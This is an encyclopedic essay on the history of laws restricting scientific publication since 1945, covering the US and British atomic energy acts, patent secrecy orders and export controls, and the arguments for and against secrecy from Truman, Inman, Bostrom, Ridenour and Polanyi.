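# Secrecy Laws and Open Science since 1945

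## How scientific results came under secrecy law after 1945

Secrecy laws for science limit what researchers may publish or share about their findings, usually to protect national security. Governments had long kept their own military research secret, but after the Second World War the law reached further. In 1946 the United States put almost all information about atomic energy under legal control, with no exception for scientists who worked something out alone, without government money or documents. Britain passed a narrower law the same year, and American laws on patents and exports placed similar limits on other fields. Scientists and officials have argued ever since about whether such laws keep dangerous knowledge from a rival for long, and how much they harm research and freedom of speech. The same argument has come up again over experiments with dangerous pathogens and over powerful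 AI models.

In this dispute, it matters who decides to keep a result unpublished. A restriction is a limit that a law or government order places on communication. Withholding is a voluntary decision by the people who hold a result to keep it back. American physicists withheld papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before any law required it, but in 1946 some of those papers would have fallen under a restriction.

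### Open publication and wartime secrecy

Before the war, physicists routinely published new results in journals, and credit went to whoever appeared in print first. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, describes a long tradition of academic scientists sharing their results freely. Research on nuclear fission spread quickly this way. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. Laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result and measured the large amount of energy that each split releases. By March 1939 further work had indicated that a splitting nucleus also gives off two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Many physicists now saw that a bomb might be possible.

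After the United States entered the war, the government controlled the press mainly by asking for its cooperation. The Office of Censorship, which President Roosevelt set up in December 1941, could open letters and cables that crossed the border, but its code of practice for newspapers and radio was voluntary. The Espionage Act of 1917, which punishes some disclosures of defence information, still applied. In June 1943 the Office asked editors, in confidence, to print nothing about atomic energy.

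Scientists inside the bomb project lived under much stricter rules. They needed a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information, granted after a background check. Under compartmentalisation, each of them received only the information that his or her own task required. The National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body of scientists and administrators who advised on weapons research, introduced this rule in 1940. Quist thinks they did so largely to convince the armed services that professors could keep a secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, then enforced it throughout the work on the bomb. For the first time, rules of this sort bound large numbers of people at universities and private companies. Quist believes the experience made peacetime controls seem less strange to leading scientists than they would have before the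 war.

### The Smyth Report

Groves lifted part of this secrecy within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima. On 11 August 1945 the War Department released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history that Groves had commissioned in 1944 from the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report, as it soon became known, described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, the course of the project, and the physics of fission and chain reactions. Smyth left out the project's approaches to building the weapon itself, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. The book sold almost 127,000 copies in its first eight printings.

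Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked from written tests. An item had to be important to a reasonable understanding of the project, or be of true scientific interest and likely to help American researchers. It also had to be harmless, which meant that competent scientists already knew it or could guess it from what they knew and the news that the project had succeeded, that it had no real bearing on making bombs, or that a small group could find it unaided. The tests specified a group of fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, working in a well-equipped college laboratory for a year or less.

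Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and need information to fulfill that responsibility. Groves also used the report to set limits on what project scientists could discuss. They could talk freely about whatever it contained, but in his foreword he threatened anyone who disclosed more with severe penalties under the Espionage Act. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, could not at first see why the Americans wanted to publish the report. After meeting Groves, he came to think that releasing some of the facts might be necessary to protect the essential ones.

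### Made secrets and facts of nature

The test of fifteen scientists and one year makes sense for only some secrets. It makes no sense for the number of bombs in the American stockpile in 1946, which was secret because officials chose to keep it so. No laboratory experiment could reveal that number. A foreign government had to get it from a person or a document, or estimate it from other leaks, and the figure would be out of date if the Army built another bomb.

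The number of neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus gives off is the same in Moscow as in Chicago, and a competent team with the right equipment can measure it. A law can keep the American measurement secret, but it cannot prevent independent discovery, in which people reach the same result without having learned it from each other. In such cases, secrecy can at most delay rivals, who need extra time to find the result themselves.

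Much of what governments most wanted to protect fell between secrets people create, such as the size of a stockpile, and facts of nature, such as a neutron count. Engineers choose a bomb design, but physics and the available materials rule out most of the alternatives, so a second team working on the same problem may well arrive at something similar. A rival who knows the relevant facts may still lack the practical skill to use them. The most useful single fact, that a bomb works, became public on 6 August 1945.

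### From the May-Johnson bill to the Atomic Energy Act

Congress took up the control of information as part of deciding who would run atomic energy in peacetime. The first proposal was the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, traces it to military lawyers who drafted it in the last weeks of the war with help from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the country's chief scientific administrators. Groves assumed that it would pass, but Manhattan Project scientists who had disliked working under the Army became a formidable lobby against it. Their main objection, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, was that the bill gave the military too much power over the future of nuclear technology. President Truman withdrew his support.

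On 20 December 1945 Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, introduced a substitute bill much closer to what the scientists wanted. Its first version, as quoted by the Department of Energy, promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and "maximum liberality" with related technical information. According to Quist, the draft would have left the results of basic nuclear research outside government control and placed some restriction on the related technical information. But it was hard to say where basic science stopped. A reactor that produces power from uranium also produces plutonium, and much of the same physics applies to both. Congress eventually concluded that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable and needed their own controls.

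A spy scandal helped move Congress toward stricter secrecy. In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press the story of Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector who had exposed an espionage ring in Canada. Wellerstein thinks Groves was not much alarmed, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. Some members of Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act would protect atomic information well enough. In April the Senate committee rewrote the atomic energy bill, adding a strict secrecy clause and a Military Liaison Committee that gave the armed forces an official role alongside the new civilian commission.

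According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Senate approved the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August. The House added an FBI investigation for every employee with access to the secret data and raised the maximum penalty to life imprisonment or death. Both changes remained in the final text.

In its account of these months, the American Physical Society treats the Act as a success for the physicists' lobbying and discusses only briefly the changes to the secrecy provisions. That seems fair on civilian control, but the physicists got far less on the control of information than McMahon's December draft had offered them.

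### Restricted Data and "born secret"

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category of information called Restricted Data. The category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as all data on producing fissionable material or using it to produce power. Only the Atomic Energy Commission, the five-member civilian body that took over from the Army, could remove data from it, and only if the Commission judged that the data "may be published without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

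Classification ordinarily begins when an official examines information and marks it as secret, but Restricted Data needs no mark or decision. If a fact fits the definition, the Atomic Energy Act covers it from the moment anyone produces it, and the only official action the Act provides for is release. Quist calls such data "born classified"; many writers say "born secret". Neither phrase appears in the Act, which refers to removing data from control but never describes Restricted Data as classified. According to Wellerstein, the clause was the last of several awkward drafts by people who wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to enforce secrecy without having the power to decide what was secret. Congress therefore made the data secret in the statute itself.

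Suppose a university chemist with no government contract and no clearance thinks of a better way to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. On the born-secret reading, having the idea is legal, but her notes are Restricted Data and she may not pass them to anyone without authorisation. Quist observes that the law could even forbid her to keep them, because she has no clearance. He also thinks the later Act of 1954 implies that information from other countries' atomic programmes is Restricted Data.

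The criminal clauses of the 1946 Act were narrower than its definition of Restricted Data. They punished a person who communicated such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that the data would have that effect. It is hard to say how much this protected a scientist who only wanted to publish, since foreign governments could read journals too. But the U.S. Congress told the Commission that the spread of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged", because free criticism is essential to scientific progress, and barred it from adding secrecy terms to research contracts beyond what the law required. McMahon defended the contradiction between secrecy and openness by arguing that finding a policy between the two extremes would produce rational discussion, but Wellerstein is plainly unconvinced.

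In practice, officials decide whether privately generated information is Restricted Data. Under rules that the Department of Energy adopted in 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make that determination, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such determination came in June 2001 and concerned a laser method of separating isotopes. Quist questions how well the 1998 rules fit the Act, since several of them assume that officials may choose whether to classify information, and the Act gives them no such choice.

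A government can prosecute someone for publishing restricted information, or it can try to stop the publication beforehand. An order forbidding publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts have traditionally been more suspicious of it than of later punishment. The government has sued only one private party to keep Restricted Data out of print, a magazine in 1979, and it dropped the case before any higher court ruled on whether the born-secret idea is constitutional.

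### What changed in 1954

The 1946 Act hindered the development of a nuclear power industry because it kept companies from seeing data they needed to design reactors. In December 1953, President Eisenhower also told the United Nations that he wanted to share the peaceful uses of the atom with friendly countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the basic system of secrecy. Restricted Data was still secret from the moment it was created, and its new definition explicitly included the design of weapons, which the old one had not mentioned.

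Congress loosened the rules for release by allowing the Commission to release data when publication carried no "undue risk" to the common defence and security. The earlier test had asked whether publication would have any adverse effect, which left little room for judgement, since almost any reactor data might help somebody a little. The new test allowed the Commission to accept a small risk for the sake of a benefit. The Act also required a continuous review of what the Commission could safely release, and it added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading information. In 1955 the Commission began to issue permits that gave companies access to Restricted Data for civil purposes, though the public still could not read it.

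The Act also let the Commission and the Defense Department move information on the military use of weapons into a separate category, later named Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret, but soldiers with ordinary military clearances can see it. The category includes stockpile numbers but not weapon design, which remains Restricted Data.

Quist finds that over time these changes released a great deal of atomic information, although the definition stayed almost the same. They also rested on a different view of the danger. In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping another country build reactors meant helping it build bombs, but the 1954 Act allowed such help and relied on safeguards to stop recipients from diverting material to weapons.

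### Executive orders, patents and exports

Most American secrets do not concern atomic energy and are classified under executive orders, which are directives from the President to the executive branch. Truman used such an order in 1951 to extend the military's system of secrecy markings to civilian agencies, and later presidents have replaced that order several times. Quist stresses that, unlike the Atomic Energy Act, these orders make information secret only when an authorised official decides that it fits the criteria. The orders apply to information that the government owns or controls, so a biologist who works with private money and has no access to government secrets is normally outside them.

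Secrecy law also applies to private inventors who seek patents. During the First World War, Congress had allowed the Commissioner of Patents to keep an invention secret until the war ended. The Invention Secrecy Act, which Truman signed in February 1952, made that power available in peacetime. The Patent Office screens patent applications and shows sensitive ones to the defence agencies. If the head of an interested agency considers that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register notice, 2025). While the order lasts, the inventor may not disclose the contents of the application, and the Patent Office neither publishes it nor grants a patent. Agencies can renew a peacetime order every year without limit.

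Quist describes the two Atomic Energy Acts as the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Patent law is an exception, though it works differently. An invention becomes secret only after an agency objects, and an inventor who never applies for a patent is not screened.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. Most orders concern inventions with some government connection. From 2020 to 2024, the Patent Office counted 674 new orders, of which 76, or about one in nine, were on private inventors, with none in 2024. These few orders matter most to the dispute. The Federation calls them constitutionally suspect because they are a prior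 restraint on the speech of a private citizen or business.

Export control requires a licence to send goods, software or technical information abroad. The Export Control Act of 1949 already applied to technical data as well as machines. Under later regulations, showing controlled data to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. These rules have exemptions for published work and for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Export controls also overlap with patent controls. Of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024, 145 were of the type the Defense Department uses for inventions under export control.

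### Britain's Atomic Energy Act

Britain had shared in the wartime project, and in 1946 the Labour government introduced its own bill. Prime Minister Clement Attlee opened the House of Commons debate on its second reading in October by telling members that "very unique conditions require very exceptional legislation" (Hansard, 1946). The bill became law on 6 November.

The UK's *Atomic Energy Act 1946* made it an offence to communicate, without the consent of the Minister of Supply, information that the person knew to describe an existing or proposed atomic energy plant, its purpose, its operation, or a process run in it. On the face of the text, most basic physics fell outside the clause, because a measurement of a property of the uranium nucleus, for example, does not describe a plant. The Act also exempted information that had already lawfully reached the general public. The American definition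 of 1946 had no such exemption, and only the Commission could remove data from it.

The Minister may not refuse consent once he is satisfied that the information "is not of importance for purposes of defence". A government speaker told the Commons that this would free everything unimportant to defence, including work on plant for research and teaching. But Raymond Blackburn, a Labour member, called the double negative "extremely cautious" and complained (Hansard, 11 October) that the government was deleting a subsection which scientists had regarded as their protection.

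The British offence is stricter than the American one in one respect, because a prosecutor has to show that the accused knew what the information described, but not that he meant to harm the country or had reason to expect that he would. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, whereas the American Act allowed the death penalty. Parliament also gave the Minister the power to serve a written notice on anyone doing atomic research, in a university or anywhere else, and require a report on the work.

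## The case for restricting publication by law

The officials who wanted secrecy laws after the war accepted openness as the rule in science but argued that some results were dangerous enough to be an exception. In his statement on the bombing of Hiroshima, which appears in Teaching American History's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, President Truman described open publication as the normal policy of American scientists and their government. But for the time being he would not release the technical processes of production or all of the military applications, while the government looked for ways to protect the country and the world from sudden destruction. Later defenders of restriction have mostly made the same argument.

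### Truman and Groves

Truman set out his reasons more fully in a message to Congress on 3 October 1945 (Truman Library, 1945). He wrote that atomic force "in ignorant or evil hands" could bring untold disaster on the nation and the world. He admitted that his proposals might seem drastic, but thought the forces involved were "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts".

Truman wanted the proposed atomic energy commission to make security rules for the information, material and equipment under its jurisdiction, with penalties for breaking them, and to interfere as little as possible with private research. Congress went well beyond this in 1946 by defining Restricted Data so broadly that it could cover a private scientist's own ideas.

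Truman also conceded that the secret would not last. He told Congress that scientists agreed almost unanimously that the essential theory was already widely known, and that most thought foreign research could catch up "in time". He therefore proposed talks on international control, first with Britain and Canada and then with other countries, but he ruled out disclosing how the United States manufactured the bomb.

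In an April 1945 memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson, General Leslie Groves wrote that if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and the chances of world peace much better (Groves, 1945). He gave a different reason for secrecy in a filmed interview (Groves and Freed, 1963). The American government was paying for the project, he said, so it was not his privilege to give away what belonged to the American people. He added that other countries, including allies, would have to work things out for themselves.

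The argument from ownership gives a general good reason to guard his project's files, but it only weakly supports restricting a chemist who has no government contract, since the public did not pay for her idea. Defenders of a law that also covers her have to rely on the danger of publishing her work.

### Inman's proposal of 1982

By the early 1980s the argument had spread to fields in which private researchers did much of the work. Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, had previously run the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government. He was particularly worried about cryptography because businesses now wanted it too and university mathematicians were publishing on it. In *Classifying Science*, Inman (1982) warned that indiscriminate publication could cause "irreversible and unnecessary harm" to national security. He also listed computer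 hardware and software, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures as sensitive.

Inman argued that foreign intelligence services collect technical data wherever they can find it. He thought the harm was much the same whether a foreign government copied the data from a journal in a library or got it from an agent. If that is right, a law that punishes spies but does not restrict journals leaves foreign governments an easy way to get the data.

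Inman suggested that peer reviewers consider potential harm to the nation, both before research started and before it was published. Researchers would be able to appeal any restriction quickly and would receive appropriate compensation. Inman presented this as an agreement between scientists and the government, but he also warned that the government might overreact if serious harm occurred before they reached one. William Carey, the executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, took the warning as a threat. In a reply printed with Inman's article, he described the choice as one between voluntary censorship by the CIA and compulsory censorship by Congress.

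Inman called it "somewhat disingenuous" for academics to claim complete scientific freedom when they routinely let companies delay or forbid publication to protect trade secrets. The comparison is useful but not exact, because a professor agrees to the terms of a company contract, while a secrecy law would also apply to people who had not agreed to it.

When critics said that the government had never made its case in public, he replied that the reasons for secrecy are often more sensitive than the information itself. He thought that congressional committees could check those reasons behind closed doors. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who is much more sceptical of secrecy, sees the same difficulty. He told D'Agostino (2021) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an official could not fully explain a decision without revealing the secret, and that in that sense the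 problem has no solution.

### Information hazards

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the discussion a more general vocabulary. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He left out the harm that false information does. Several of his categories matter for secrecy laws:

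- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable team may need only the thought that fission could power a bomb, or the news that somebody has built one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. An attacker has countless options, and a warning about the most dangerous ones shortens the search.

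Secrecy laws work best against data hazards, because officials can restrict a blueprint more easily than an idea. There may also be some point in discouraging discussion of facts that anyone can look up, since drawing attention to them can create a risk, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But he warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the subject is worth pursuing.

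Bostrom catalogues the ways in which true information can do harm, without estimating how common or serious these harms are. His catalogue gives defenders of restriction a reason to reject the assumption that spreading a truth is always harmless. Bostrom himself does not argue for secrecy laws. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, and he notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

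### What the case assumes

The case for restriction depends on several separate claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

**Delay is worth having, even if the secret will not last.** Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the most charitable argument for nuclear secrecy is that it may not stop a country from building a bomb, but if it adds expense or time, diplomats have longer to work. He did not think the argument was crazy, but said evidence for it was hard to establish.

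*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, gives a smaller example. During the Second World War the Navy developed a copper-based paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. Previously, they had to dock about every six months. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy him to analyse and make it within a reasonable time. A patent application was different, he said, because it "tells the complete story". A secrecy order on the application would therefore have delayed even a rival who already had the paint. It is harder to say whether atomic secrecy delayed rivals much, since Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed some of the secrets to Moscow.

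**Publication cannot be undone.** Wellerstein recalled a remark by Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that a secret once released is released forever. An official who wrongly keeps a result secret, by contrast, can release it later. Because publication is irreversible, a government may want a prior restraint even when it could prosecute afterwards. Even the *Bulletin*, which generally opposed secrecy, held back material on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and so kept the option of publishing it later.

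Publication is harder to reverse than secrecy, but this difference is easy to overstate. If secrecy delays a medical treatment by a year, releasing the research later does not help the patients who died in the meantime.

**A scientist who publishes first gets the credit, but if somebody misuses the result, the victims are usually strangers.** Economists call this an external cost, and it is a standard reason for regulation. This problem can arise even when the scientist is not selfish. Bostrom thinks scholars are very likely to be biased in favour of their own field, and suggests that outsiders should help decide which research to promote. An author may also be unable to know which detail a foreign laboratory is missing, while an intelligence agency might know. Carey, however, thought scientists at the leading edge of their fields were better placed than CIA officials to recognise a result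 that affected national security.

**When many people can publish, the least cautious one decides.** Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on personal judgement, the action will happen more often than it should. This is true even if all the members want only the common good. In the paper's opening example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

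The risk that someone will publish a harmful result grows with the number of scientists who have it. Suppose that publishing a certain result would do more harm than good, and that each scientist who has it independently runs a 5 per cent risk (an invented figure) of thinking otherwise and publishing it. The chance that at least one of *n* scientists publishes is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 per cent for one scientist, about 40 per cent for ten and about 92 per cent for fifty. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares the effect to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because the winning bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most.

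Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. A law is one way to enforce it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* replies that people who understand the problem will allow for it. A scientist who notices that nine colleagues have the same result and have all kept quiet should take their silence as evidence against publishing. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that the 2016 paper concedes that history does not clearly support conformity.

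Secrecy law can also produce the opposite bias, toward secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a single agency head can block a patent by objecting, so the outcome depends on the most cautious official.

Voluntary restraint fails when one person refuses, because a scientist who stays silent while a competitor publishes the same result gives up the credit without keeping the result secret. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results on fission. Under the plan that emerged, authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but ask the editors to delay printing them. According to Quist, the editors of the major journals and most of the American and English scientists in the field agreed. But the organisers had trouble communicating with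 Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and some Americans saw no need for the plan. It did not go into effect that year.

In *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), the historian Michael Falcone sees a parallel in the 1970s, when other scientists fiercely opposed a call for a voluntary pause in genetic engineering research. Defenders of restriction conclude that only a law can bind those who refuse. The 1939 episode only partly supports them. An American statute could have silenced the doubters in the United States, but it would not have applied to Joliot in Paris. And in June 1940 American physicists set up a working system for reviewing fission papers without any law.

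### Weighing delay against cost

A simple formula brings out what the argument from delay needs. Let *h* be the harm that a restriction avoids for each month of delay, and *d* the number of months by which it delays a rival. Let *c* be the cost of the restriction per month, such as slower research, and *t* the number of months it stays in force. Then:

gain = *h·d* − *c·t*

The numbers in this table are invented, with *h* = 10 and *c* = 2.

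| Delay to the rival (*d*) | Time in force (*t*) | Harm avoided (*h·d*) | Cost (*c·t*) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| 12 months | 60 months | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 12 months | 120 months | 120 | 240 | −120 |
| 1 month | 24 months | 10 | 48 | −38 |

A restriction on publication does good only until a rival has the result. After that it only does harm, so a government should lift it at about that point. In practice the government may not know when a rival has caught up, particularly if the rival is secretive too.

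American law has often let restrictions continue by default. The House Committee on Government Operations found that secrecy orders from the Korean War period could stay in force without review until 1979 because they were tied to the state of emergency Truman proclaimed in 1950. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until February 1975. Inman, citing wartime intelligence files, was right that many secrets eventually come out. Under the formula, though, they can come out too late for the restriction to have been worthwhile.

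The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A secrecy order may benefit the whole country while one inventor bears the loss. Compensation could correct this, as Inman proposed, but the House committee called the inventor's existing right to it "more illusory than real". The committee heard that inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, and that the department had denied ten of them.

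The formula cannot account for rights. A calculated gain of 72 will not change the mind of someone who thinks the government has no right to forbid a private citizen to publish.

Harm to public oversight is also hard to take into account, because it comes from many secrets together. Wellerstein observes that releasing one small technical fact will rarely do much for democracy but could, at worst, have terrible consequences, so waiting seems sensible. When officials reason this way about thousands of facts, they end up with what he calls an "incredibly swollen collection of secrets". He believes this secrecy kept most Americans ignorant of how large the nuclear stockpile had become and left decisions about it to very few people.

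The calculation changes if the feared harm is a single catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, because the harm no longer builds up month by month. Delay then helps only if it makes the catastrophe less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm and that a restriction lowers its probability from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The expected benefit is 1,000 units, well above the loss of 240 from ten years of secrecy.

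But delay may only postpone the danger. It lowers the probability only if people use the time gained to do something useful, such as agree on a treaty or develop a vaccine. If secrecy slows the vaccine and raises the probability by the same tenth of a percentage point, the restriction does 1,000 units of harm. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened. With stakes this high, people who disagree slightly about the odds can reach opposite conclusions about the law.

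### Secrets that nature does not keep

The most common objection is that no law can prevent independent discovery. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at General Electric, told a committee after the war that secrecy would not save the United States. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, he pointed out that Britain and Russia had already announced atomic programmes, and that France, Switzerland and Sweden had the necessary skills. He also thought that too much secrecy had backfired even before Hiroshima. In June 1945 the military barred American and British atomic scientists from attending a meeting in Moscow, which he thought should have alerted the Russians. Bostrom later described a very similar danger from clumsy suppression.

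Defenders of restriction can accept most of this and reply that they want only a temporary lead. Truman had already told Congress that other countries would catch up. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on what the government plans to do with the lead.

Truman wanted time to negotiate, which required an agreement both sides could accept. Groves set a very demanding standard for one. He told the same committee that inspectors would have to be able to go everywhere in the world, even into private houses. Harold Urey, another Nobel laureate, thought international inspection could work.

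A country that only wants to stay ahead has to combine secrecy with a steady supply of new discoveries, since the old ones will leak. Bostrom points out that it may be impossible to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond what the enemy has. In that case, inventing new weapons faster does not lengthen the lead, and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. A country that is already well ahead might do better to slow its own weapons research.

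Carey was hostile to Inman's plan, but he accepted that secrecy could give a temporary advantage in one field, nuclear weapons. He wrote that the "born classified" rule for weapons-related research had not stopped other countries from learning to make nuclear weapons, but had served American security "reasonably well". He thought the government should make its case to Congress if it wanted the same treatment for cryptography.

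## The case for open communication of discoveries

Many scientists who had worked on wartime weapons thought that even a temporary lead was not worth the harm secrecy would do. According to Wellerstein's article in *Physics Today*, the Manhattan Project veterans who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists insisted that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet scientists were just as able to discover facts about nature. They conceded that secrecy might slow another nuclear power slightly, but argued that it would severely damage the United States' own research, since science needs open communication.

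The physicist Edward Condon and the lawyer James Newman, who both developed this argument, worked for Senator McMahon's committee while it was considering the atomic energy bill. The record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) for 6 December lists Condon as scientific adviser and Newman as special assistant. People with very different politics later supported openness. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr hoped it would prevent an arms race, while Edward Teller thought it would help the United States win such a race and had himself pushed for the hydrogen bomb.

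### Other people can find the same facts

Louis Ridenour, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, had spent the war working on radar. In his 1946 article "Secrecy in Science", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued that a country cannot own a fact of nature, and he gave three cases in which people had independently made the same discovery.

In the Compton effect, X-rays lose energy when they bounce off electrons. In 1923 Arthur Compton in St Louis and Peter Debye in Zurich both explained this by treating the X-rays as particles, and they published within months of each other.

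Ridenour's next case was the synchrotron, a machine that accelerates particles to very high energies. In earlier machines, particles approaching the speed of light fell out of step with the electric field that was pushing them. In 1944, Vladimir Veksler in Moscow worked out how to keep them in step. Edwin McMillan, an American, had the same idea in 1945 without having seen Veksler's work.

The cavity magnetron, which produces powerful radio waves of very short wavelength, made small, accurate radar sets possible. John Randall and Harry Boot built one in Birmingham in early 1940, and the British guarded it closely and took it to the United States in secret that September. But two Soviet engineers, Alekseev and Malyarov, had built a similar device a few years earlier, and they described it in a Russian journal in 1940. An American engineering journal printed a translation in 1944, during the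 war.

The magnetron is the most useful of these examples for a dispute about secrecy law because it had great military value. The United States spent nearly $3 billion on radar, one and a half times what it spent on atomic bombs, according to TIME's *Science* (1945). Yet much of the physics behind its best radar equipment was openly available in journals.

The three cases show that independent discovery happens, but not how often or how soon. Ridenour chose them because they supported his argument, and a list of discoveries that nobody repeated for ten years would have supported the opposite conclusion. The gaps also varied, from a few months for the Compton effect to about three years for the magnetron, a delay that can matter a great deal in a war or an arms race.

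The magnetron also shows that a country can have the central idea behind a weapon and still lack the weapon. During the war the Soviet Union did not turn its magnetron into radar on anything like the British and American scale. Defenders of secrecy made a similar point about the bomb, saying that the main obstacles were in engineering and that the Soviet Union had first-rate scientists but not the industrial laboratories and skilled engineers of the United States. Ridenour's examples do little to answer this, since a small team could build a magnetron but not a uranium separation plant.

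Participants at a conference on atomic energy in Denver, including Compton and other leading figures from the bomb project, concluded in December 1945 that other nations could develop the bomb in three to five years whatever the United States kept secret. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, within that range, although Soviet scientists had help from spies.

### Knowing that it can be done

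A government that does not know whether a weapon is possible risks spending a fortune on nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bomb project costs $2 billion, that success would be worth $10 billion to the government, and that its advisers put the chance of success at 10 per cent. The expected value is $1 billion, less than the cost, so the government should not start. If another country explodes a bomb, the advisers know a bomb is possible and doubt only whether their own engineers can build one. If they now put the chance at 60 per cent, the expected value rises to $6 billion and the project is worth its cost.

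Military officers had long held that the only way to keep a device secret was to hide its existence, and after Hiroshima that was no longer possible for the bomb. TIME's *International* column summed up the scientists' view: "The secret about the secret was that there was no lasting secret."

A group of captured German physicists gave an early indication of how much the news that an atomic bomb had been made could help others work out how to make one. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Americans had made a bomb. Eight days after the bombing of Hiroshima, he gave the others a lecture that explained fairly well how one could work. The episode is only suggestive, because he had worked on fission for years and historians disagree about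 how much of this he already knew.

This part of the argument can also support secrecy. If news of a success alone helps a rival so much, a government has a strong reason to conceal the next success completely. The scientists' point applies better to details that are still secret after the news is out. Once a rival knows that the thing works, hiding the details gains less than before but hinders the country's own researchers just as much.

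### Criticism and unexpected connections

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the example of a very large jigsaw puzzle to explain why researchers need to see each other's results. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works on them alone, the group makes almost no progress, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. The helpers do much better if they work in sight of one another, because whenever one of them fits a piece, the others can look for the next step that it makes possible.

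Polanyi thought scientists coordinate without central direction because each one chooses problems in light of what others have just published. He also thought that, although no one can judge all of science, each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, and the overlap between these fields keeps standards roughly consistent. Polanyi was mainly arguing against central planning of research, not against secrecy laws. But his account implies that compartmentalisation is a bad way to do science, since it gives each worker part of a problem and forbids them to look at anyone else's part.

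Dividing scientists into sealed groups could block most of the possible exchanges between them. A hundred scientists form 4,950 possible pairs, but if a manager divides them into ten sealed groups of ten, only 450 pairs, or about 9 per cent, can still talk. If a discovery requires two people to combine what they know, they will usually be in different groups. This rough figure exaggerates the loss, because a sensible manager puts people who need each other in the same group and senior staff can see across groups, though it is harder to plan for connections that nobody expects.

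Leo Szilard, who had tried to organise the withholding of fission papers in 1939, told McMahon's committee that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, as Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* (*New York Times*, December 1945). Szilard said American scientists should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for a bomb, but the people who held the relevant facts could not "put 2 and 2 together". Three refugee scientists in Britain, Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Francis Simon, could talk more freely and reached that conclusion first. The American government learned of their conclusions in mid-1941.

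Szilard also said that security rules had stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process themselves. McMahon took the testimony seriously enough to suggest that General Groves might want to rebut it.

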